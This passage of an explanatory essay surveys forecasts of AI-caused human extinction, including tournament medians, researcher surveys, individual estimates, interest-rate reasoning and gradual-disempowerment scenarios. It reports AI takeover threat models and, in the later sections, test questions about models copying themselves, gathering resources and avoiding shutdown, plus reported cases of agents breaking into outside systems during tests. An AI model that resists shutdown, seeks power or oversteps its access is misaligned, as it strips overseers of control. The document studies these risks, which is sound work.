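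The people with the best scores gave lower estimates. The median probability of extinction by 2050 was 0.002% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.03% among all superforecasters. Among AI experts, it was 0.08% for the top fifth, which was only five people, and 1.1% overall.

### The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

These are the median probabilities that AI causes human extinction or reduces the population below 5,000.

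| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The middle row is closest to the thirty-year question, which ends in October 2056, though people usually quote the bottom row. If the risk between 2050 and 2100 is spread evenly, the six extra years raise the superforecasters' figure to about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400, and the AI experts' figure to about 1.3%. The experts' figure is then slightly above 0.9%, the lower result from the two chains worked out earlier, and the superforecasters' figure is far below it.

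The groups also disagree about when the danger comes. The superforecasters' medians put more than 90% of the risk before 2100 in the second half of the century, while the experts' medians put a little over 60% of it there. Dividing each increase by the number of years gives a rough hazard rate:

| Period | Superforecasters, per year | AI experts, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
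| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The superforecasters' rate is still rising after 2050, whereas the experts' rate has begun to fall. These rates are only a guide, because the medians at different dates may not match any one person's forecasts. But they show why a figure for 2100 is a poor basis for a thirty-year estimate. A proportionate share of the superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100 would put the risk by 2050 at about 0.14%, almost five times their actual estimate.

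Superforecasters also thought that an early disaster would leave survivors. They gave a 0.73% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, about 24 times their figure for extinction. For 2100, the ratio was less than six. The AI experts' ratio was between four and five for both dates. The superforecasters seem to have given more weight to the time and effort it would take to kill the last few thousand people.

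People within each group disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability for 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. The format of the question may affect answers as much as any argument does, since members of the public gave far lower probabilities when the institute asked for odds and showed them examples of rare events.

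Although the superforecasters gave low probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks.

### Why months of debate changed so little

The organisers hoped that the two groups would converge as experts contributed knowledge and superforecasters contributed judgement. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, because news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the experts.

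Some of the arguments made no progress. Karger described one in which an expert relied on the figures in Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, blamed the format, saying in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He changed the mind of one colleague who thought AI might never understand cause and effect, but he suspected that this person had other doubts they never discussed. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small share of the participants and the institute says it recruited well-published AI researchers.

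About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up were also unusual. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore be higher than a random sample of AI specialists would have given.

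Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. People who will soon find out whether they were right have a reason to be careful, but when the answer is decades away, they can look for evidence that supports what they already think with little risk of embarrassment. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

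The first of those findings has a simpler explanation. If the danger begins when AI overtakes people, and that is twenty years away, someone very worried about 2100 should be fairly relaxed about 2024. The second finding is harder to dismiss, because misjudging one's colleagues has nothing to do with when AI arrives. Neither finding shows that the sceptics were right, since they had just as little feedback on their long-range forecasts.

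Both groups gave almost exactly the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. The groups disagreed most about AI, which lacks the long record that forecasters can use for natural risks.

### Are the tournament's figures out of date?

Participants gave their last answers in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they were wrong about the speed of AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2060, and the median expert in 2046.

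An earlier date for AGI might not change their estimates of extinction risk much, judging by their answers to the follow-up questions that assumed AGI by 2070.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

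The first row differs from the earlier medians because not everyone answered the later questions. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI would arrive, but it was still only 1%, half the experts' estimate without that assumption. So the two groups disagreed mostly about what AGI would do, and much less about whether it would arrive.

A superforecaster who now expects AGI in the 2030s, but whose other opinions have not changed, should probably give a thirty-year estimate several times higher than 0.07%, though perhaps still below 1%. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most did not want to change their answers.

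In the last two rows, extending the forecast period by a century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts'. The experts answered as if the risk were concentrated in the transition to AGI, while the superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to continue or to arrive late.

### Did AI researchers notice the time limit?

The research group AI Impacts instead sends a questionnaire to people who have published at the leading AI conferences. Respondents don't work in teams or debate their answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those invited.

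Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction. Every version was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers also count futures in which people survive.

| What the respondent had to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, with no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
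| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, with no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Removing the time limit made almost no difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean rose by less than two percentage points, which could be chance. If the respondents had thought the yearly risk was constant, their answers with and without the limit should have been far apart, since a risk of 5% a century compounds to more than 99% over ten thousand years.

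Perhaps they thought that nearly all the danger lies in the coming century, which is reasonable for someone who thinks the risk comes from the transition to advanced AI. As a group, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, so a century would leave plenty of time for the transition.

Alternatively, they may have paid little attention to the horizon and used 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The last row of the table supports this explanation. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the third question should get a probability no higher than the first. But its median was 10%, twice the first question's 5%. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, so the difference is less likely to be an accident of sampling.

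Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. If a few words can raise the median estimate more than removing the deadline does, the estimate without a deadline is very weak evidence about the next ten thousand years.

Converting the hundred-year answers into thirty-year ones requires guessing how the risk is spread over time. If the yearly risk were constant, the median of 5% would become 1.5% over thirty years and the mean of 14.4% would become 4.6%. These thirty-year figures would be higher if respondents expected the danger to peak around the middle of the century. They would be lower for extinction alone, but we can't tell from the survey which respondents feared extinction and which feared disempowerment.

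### People who work on the danger

The highest group estimates come from people whose job is to prevent an AI catastrophe. The 59 attendees surveyed in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They gave even odds of AGI by 2033.

The respondents know the arguments better than almost anyone, but few people spend their careers on a danger they think negligible. The organisers invited leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, and published only the answers of those who agreed to share them. A poll of people who had looked into AI risk, found the arguments unconvincing and gone to work on something else might give a very different figure, but nobody seems to have run one.

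To find out what lies behind such differences, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025. Most saw AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and gather resources. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

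Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't fully explain why sceptics think the risk is low. Field's data fit that explanation, but they would look the same if worry led people to read about AI safety. The tournament is better evidence. Its superforecasters spent months with people who knew the arguments and were paid to explain them, and the superforecasters' median estimate fell slightly, although McCluskey may be right that many of them never looked closely enough.

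### What individuals have said

Well-known individuals' figures get more attention than any survey, and they are harder to compare because each person chooses the event and the deadline.

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 2021 | AI that seeks power causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | 0.00002% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |
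| Lina Khan | 2023 | AI causes human extinction | None given | About 15% |
| Scott Alexander | 2023 | AI causes human extinction | None given | 33%, then 20–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | AI causes human extinction | Thirty years | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

Hinton's figure is the only one in the table with a thirty-year deadline. Hubinger's thirty-year figure must also be above 10%, and it would be above 27% if he expected the yearly risk to stay the same. Ord's 10% covers a century, which comes to about 3% over thirty years if the risk is spread evenly, and it includes catastrophes that people survive.

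Karger recalls a podcast interview in which Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist. When the interviewers asked whether that meant a probability of zero, she said no, perhaps 15%. In ordinary conversation, 15% can mean that something probably won't happen, but a 15% chance of collapse would be alarming in an engineer's report on a bridge. Khan's figure is about forty times the superforecasters' median for 2100.

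Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is unusual in having published his estimate both before and after seeing other people's. He first put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. The tournament's results bothered him because he could not easily dismiss both the experts and the people with the best forecasting records. But he found the sceptics' arguments weak when he read them, and lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%. He pointed out that the tournament's participants had been just as unwilling to move their estimates towards each other's.

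Averaging the estimates in the table would be a mistake even if they all described the same event, because the people who gave them are not a representative sample. Journalists ask Hinton for a number because he left Google to warn people about AI, and they seldom ask the many researchers who have never thought about the question.

### What interest rates could reveal

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the world or end it. Unlike people who only talk about extinction, investors who lend for thirty years risk money, because they lose it if nobody is alive to be repaid.

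Suppose Clara will normally lend $100 for a year if she gets $101 back. If she comes to believe there is a 2% chance that everyone will be dead by then, she will want about $103 back to make up for the risk. She might prefer to spend the money now. If most people felt the same way, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend.

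Rates should also rise if people expect AI to make them rich. Someone who expects to earn ten times as much in 2050 has little reason to go without things today, so they will save less or borrow against their future income. A standard formula in economics contains both effects:

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists often put γ between 1 and 2.

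Chow, Halperin and Mazlish showed that real interest rates have tended to be higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. Yet at the start of 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded less than 2%. Since both a very good and a very bad outcome should push rates up, they concluded that investors did not expect AI to bring about either soon. If the market was wrong, anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise.

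The argument is much stronger against explosive growth than against extinction. If everybody expected AI to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year for thirty years, the formula would add at least eight percentage points to the rate, and no one could miss it. The effect of extinction risk is far smaller:

| Chance of extinction within thirty years | Added to the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (superforecasters, adjusted to 2056) | 0.002 percentage points |
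| 1.3% (AI experts, adjusted to 2056) | 0.04 points |
| 10% (Hinton's lower figure) | 0.35 points |
| 20% (Hinton's upper figure) | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

Real rates move by more than this for reasons unrelated to AI. The yield on those American bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to above 2% in 2023, largely because the central bank was fighting inflation. According to the table, an increase in the risk of extinction from zero to nearly 50% would have had a similar effect. Bond prices might therefore show that investors don't think extinction is more likely than not, but they can't show whether investors agree with Hinton or with the superforecasters. A later rise in rates would be just as hard to interpret, since government borrowing or faster growth could have caused it.

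Investors who expect extinction also have little incentive to trade on that belief. An investor who is right can profit only if other people become frightened early enough for rates to rise while she is still alive. If AI kills everyone without much warning, or if most investors never take the idea seriously, her bet loses money every year until extinction. She could instead borrow heavily and spend the money, but banks limit borrowing against uncertain future income, and someone who puts the risk at 10% still has a 90% chance of having to repay the loan.

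AI might push interest rates down, because workers who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to save more. So does anyone who thinks that people who own property when AI arrives will do very well and everyone else will have nothing to sell. This extra saving would partly hide the effect of any fear of extinction on rates.

Bond prices are even less useful for the ten-thousand-year question. At a real interest rate of 2%, payments more than three hundred years away would account for only about a quarter of 1% of the price of a bond that paid interest for ever.

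## A study that compared forecasts for 2100 with forecasts for the next thousand years

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people for forecasts for both 2100 and the next thousand years, which makes it possible to see how each person's estimate changes over a much longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They mainly wanted to find out why months of argument in the earlier tournament had changed so few minds. A participant suggested the thousand-year survey.

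### Who took part

The researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed with each other. Eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 during the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the researchers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The researchers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Because both groups were hand-picked, an average of their forecasts would not represent anybody.

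Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and could question AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. This but-for test is looser than the direct cause that the thirty-year and ten-thousand-year questions require, though the catastrophe would not count if everyone had chosen to become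 a digital entity. Because the panel could not meet after an extinction, in that case the test only defines what forecasters should imagine.

| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments don't explain much of the change.

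The groups also disagreed about how likely AI is to kill most people, even if some survive. The sceptics' median forecast was a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%.

### From 0.12% to 30%

The thousand-year survey asked about six outcomes, worded so that they didn't overlap:

- People use AI to cause human extinction.
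- AI causes extinction intentionally.
- AI causes extinction unintentionally.
- Misuse of AI, or AI with the wrong goals, halves the human population.
- Misuse of AI lowers average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10.
- AI with the wrong goals, or an accident, lowers it below 4 out of 10.

The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. 80,000 Hours summarised this by saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe over that period, which is fair as long as readers don't take "catastrophe" to mean extinction.

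If the sceptics' figures of 0.12% and 30% were about the same outcome, they would imply that the sceptics expect the danger to rise sharply after 2100. The constant-rate formula would put the sceptics' risk at about 1.6 in 100,000 a year up to 2100 and at an average of about 36 in 100,000 a year over the thousand years, 23 times as high. The concerned group's risk would fall from about 290 in 100,000 a year to an average of 51.

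But the researchers widened the outcome as well as lengthening the period. They also asked about the six outcomes by 2100, so it is possible to change one thing at a time:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the six within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Widening the forecast from existential catastrophe to the six outcomes multiplies the sceptics' figure by more than 60, while extending the period from 2100 to the next thousand years multiplies it by only about four. The wider outcome also accounts for most of the agreement between the groups. The concerned group's median for 2100 is 167 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times as high for the six outcomes.

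The participants divided the thousand years into three periods, which gives yearly rates for a single, unchanging set of outcomes:

| Period | Sceptics: chance | Yearly rate | Concerned: chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 7.6% | 103 in 100,000 | 35% | 559 in 100,000 |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 139 in 100,000 | 3% | 47 in 100,000 |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 35 in 100,000 | 1% | 2 in 100,000 |

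The yearly risk implied by the sceptics' forecasts rises by about a third after 2100 and then falls to a quarter of its peak. These rates are rough because they come from medians, and the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% instead of 30%.

If each group's last rate continued for another nine thousand years, the sceptics would reach 97% and the concerned group 49%. Nobody asked the participants about so long a period, and many might reject the extrapolation. Still, a person who expects the danger to last can be much less worried than someone else about this century but more worried about the next ten thousand years.

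It is harder to say what the participants thought about extinction alone. The survey gives these medians for 2100:

| How AI causes extinction by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI does it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| People misuse AI | 0.03% | 0.5% |

These add up to 0.06% for the sceptics and 15.5% for the concerned group. Extinction makes up less than 1% of the sceptics' total for the six outcomes by 2100, and a little under half of the concerned group's. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people will misuse AI in a way that makes life miserable, which is far higher than their figure for extinction and twice the concerned group's figure for the same outcome.

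If extinction kept the same share of each group's total for a thousand years, the sceptics' 30% would include about 0.24% for extinction, and the concerned group's 40% would include about 18%. The two groups would disagree about extinction almost as much as they did in their forecasts for 2100. The share could also grow, since some sceptics thought an AI might eventually be able to kill everyone but would not have time to do it this century. The published medians don't show whether the sceptics expected the share to stay the same or grow.

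### Powerful AI by 2100, but people in charge until 2450

Both groups thought it very likely that someone would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, although people often assume they disagree about this. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. The researchers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, in the judgement of a panel of economists.

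The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, at least 350 years after they expected powerful AI.

In written comments and three follow-up calls, sceptics gave several reasons for such a slow transition:

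- The last 5% of tasks may include many of the most important ones. Self-driving cars learned to handle ordinary roads long before they could handle every road.
- Physical skill may arrive much later than mental skill, and an AI needs it to control resources in the physical world.
- AI may run out of useful training data. Two sceptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.
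- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The first three reasons could easily explain a delay of decades. They explain three and a half centuries less convincingly, because companies would have powerful AI to help them build robots and automate the remaining tasks. The late date makes more sense if the sceptics were thinking about control, since a machine can be better than people at almost everything without having power over them. Some sceptics expected AI to remain a tool, like the internet. Others expected people or rival AI systems to keep it in check, or humans and AI to merge gradually. Three of the eleven sceptics answered that AI would never displace humanity, which also pushes the median later.

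Nor did everyone think displacement would be bad. Some participants said they could imagine good futures in which AI was the main force.

If AI can't overpower people before 2450, that rules out most of the ways it could cause extinction by 2056, other than misuse and accidents, but it removes only about 4% of the ten thousand years. A sceptic who gives a low estimate for thirty years only because they expect everything to take longer than people think has very little reason to give a low estimate for ten thousand years.

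### What the groups disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides had misunderstood each other. They think the sides had not, because members of each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants also said they were satisfied with the people on the other side. However, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary, noted that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

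The researchers trace much of the disagreement to four questions, including how long AI will take to far surpass people at everything that matters and how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction. Sceptics said that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which would require killing everybody. One sceptic, whom the study calls Blake, asked who would go to the trouble of hunting down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants replied that an AI needn't want anyone dead to cause extinction. Greenblatt makes the same point about industrial expansion.

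They also disagreed about what AI would learn from training on human data. One sceptic expected it to absorb human values, as a child raised among people does. Stella, a concerned participant, pointed out that someone can learn to predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal. An AI might likewise imitate people in familiar situations and behave very differently in new ones.

The other two questions are whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Sceptics expected people to notice early accidents and react. Concerned participants thought competition would push companies and governments to carry on.

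Different starting assumptions lay behind these questions. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought many unlikely things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and they found it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought humanity's survival would require many unlikely things to go right, and the claim they found extraordinary was that people would live safely beside something much more intelligent.

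The researchers also report that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this showed. One said it could be special pleading, unless the same people trusted such arguments on other subjects. Another thought it followed from the group's position, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. A third accepted this explanation but still doubted the arguments, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and these had failed to persuade people with unusually good forecasting records who had little to lose by changing their minds.

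The third commenter's point is reasonable for this century but weaker over a thousand years, because the sceptics themselves gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome and several found even their low estimates for 2100 worrying. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### The search for evidence that could arrive by 2030

The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the participants suggested about 250. Participants spent around ten minutes on each of 33 of the best, and around an hour on each of four that the researchers had worded more carefully.

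For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and how high they would then put the risk by 2100. The researchers could calculate the estimate after a "no" because a participant's current estimate must equal the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some version of this question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

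Here is how it works for the typical pair, Blake, the sceptic with the cockroaches, and Yael, a concerned participant:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2100, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk by 2100 after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk by 2100 after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would widen the gap between their forecasts, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried at all. The gap would narrow only if the answer were "no". The researchers combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance of a "yes", which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than before. By the study's own measure, which is based on logarithms, the reduction is about 5%.

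The reduction is small partly because very confident sceptics can't consistently expect to change their minds much. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to finding evidence that will raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Also, most of what the groups disagree about would happen in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100.

The table shows the median answers to five of the questions. Without any such news, the medians were about 0.1% and 20% to 25%.

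| What happens by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk by 2100 if it happens: sceptics | Risk by 2100 if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
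| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

Each group would change its forecasts most if people like themselves changed their minds. If three well-known alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6%, while most sceptics would not change their forecasts. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to widen the typical gap between the groups by about 10%. Impressive feats by AI and faster economic growth in the United States would hardly matter to the median member of either group.

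Participants disagreed about whether some evidence implied a higher or lower risk. Ten said that a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would increase the risk by 2100, eight said it would reduce it and four said it would make no difference. Such growth could mean that AI had become dangerously capable, or that people had learned to control it well enough to become rich.

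People also may not know how events would change their forecasts. The researchers asked about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate was that these disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the group's median estimate was that they would lower the risk to 17%, perhaps because they would alarm people while there was still time to act. Concerned participants said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered theirs during the study because of new interest in AI policy.

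### What would count as a dangerous ability?

The METR question is loosely worded. A model has to produce a workable plan for copying itself, but it needn't carry the plan out. METR or a similar group decides what counts as effective. James, one of the sceptics, objected that a model might only barely have all three abilities, that it needn't harm anyone, and that a "yes" would probably make people work harder on safety.

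A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong found several of the definitions confusing. The reader argued that one version of the requirements was much harder than the others for a leading model, because such models run on specialised hardware and servers, and that meeting it would take a team of engineers if humans did it. If the definitions are unclear, two forecasters could give very different probabilities because they had different requirements in mind.

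Rosenberg and colleagues concede much of this in the study. They say some questions may have seemed uninformative only because of their wording, and that people's existing beliefs affect how they read a question. Someone who expects dangerous AI will take "resists being shut down" to mean defying a government, while a sceptic will picture a harmless model that technically meets the definition. The researchers think better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

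AI systems in 2025 and 2026 could work without help for much longer than those the participants knew in 2023, and developers have reported cases of agents breaking into outside computer systems during tests. Breaking into a computer is one way to acquire resources, but it doesn't show that a model could keep running after its developer tried to switch it off, which is the part of the question James and other sceptics would probably want demonstrated. With four years still to go, these incidents make the median sceptic's 1% look too low, though they don't amount to a "yes".

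The question about disabling an AI that has sought power may be closer to a "yes", because hacking is one of the behaviours that qualify. The answer depends largely on whether pausing a model and repairing its safeguards counts as trying to disable it.

Neither answer would turn the sceptics into worriers, if their forecasts from 2023 are a guide. Suppose a typical sceptic now gives a 30% chance that METR or a similar group will find all three abilities by the end of 2030. By the medians in the study, their estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 should rise from about 0.1% to:

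0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.37%

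## Slower and broader ways in which AI could end humanity

The most useful question in that study concerned AI systems that can avoid being switched off. Some researchers are at least as worried about systems that nobody will want to switch off, because they work well and obey their owners. If such systems slowly take over running the world, people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. This possibility is much of the reason some forecasters give a low estimate for the next few decades and a high one for the distant future, even though a slow decline does not count as direct extinction.

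### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think the larger reason is that nobody has ever been able to run an economy or an army without people. A government that let its workers starve would soon lose its tax revenue and its soldiers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

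AI could end this dependence. Companies that let AI systems make their decisions would outcompete those that wait for human approval, so wages would eventually fall towards zero and people would have little money to influence what companies make. Governments would collect most of their taxes from AI businesses and use machines as police and soldiers. Officials would then have less practical reason to keep citizens healthy, educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil states, whose rulers depend less on citizens because they don't need their taxes.

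Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems write most of the news and talk mostly to each other, they could keep spreading an idea that is disastrous for people.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with a basic income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

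Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than they are today but control a tiny share of a much larger economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs, even if entertainment might still be almost free. In the second case, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive.

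The step from there to extinction is the weakest in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues give it only a few sentences, with no probability or date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the same process, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. Some of them would die, but human extinction would require much more than that.

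As a rough calculation, suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's total income stays the same, so that their share falls from nearly everything to 1%. Manufactured goods might be cheaper than ever, but the supply of land can't grow much, so its price could also rise a hundredfold. People could then afford about 1% of the farmland they use now, which would feed 80 million people at today's yields. This would be by far the worst disaster in history, but humanity would survive it. People's share of the economy would have to fall below about 1 in 1.6 million before they couldn't afford enough land for even 5,000 survivors.

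This calculation assumes that the law still protects human property. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, have suggested that people might become too weak to defend what they own. It also assumes that nobody gives food away. Horses lost nearly all their work to engines in the twentieth century, but tens of millions are still alive, largely because people like having them around. A few rich people or AI systems with a mild fondness for humans could keep us alive too.

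This route would count as AI directly causing extinction if AI-run companies knowingly covered the last farmland with data centres, but not if people got poorer and had fewer children until none were left.

### Many small harms instead of one decisive event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes one overwhelming disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived brings it down, along with its machines. Greenhouse gases do damage in a similar way, since no single emission matters much but their effects add up.

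Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

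Each step in this sequence is fairly plausible except the last, in which the collapse has to become permanent or kill everyone. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

That helps to explain how a collapse could spread around the world, but not why nobody would survive. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity. The people who depend least on world trade and electricity would suffer least from losing them, and extinction would require their deaths too. AI systems could not easily kill the survivors, because the systems need the power grid more than subsistence farmers do.

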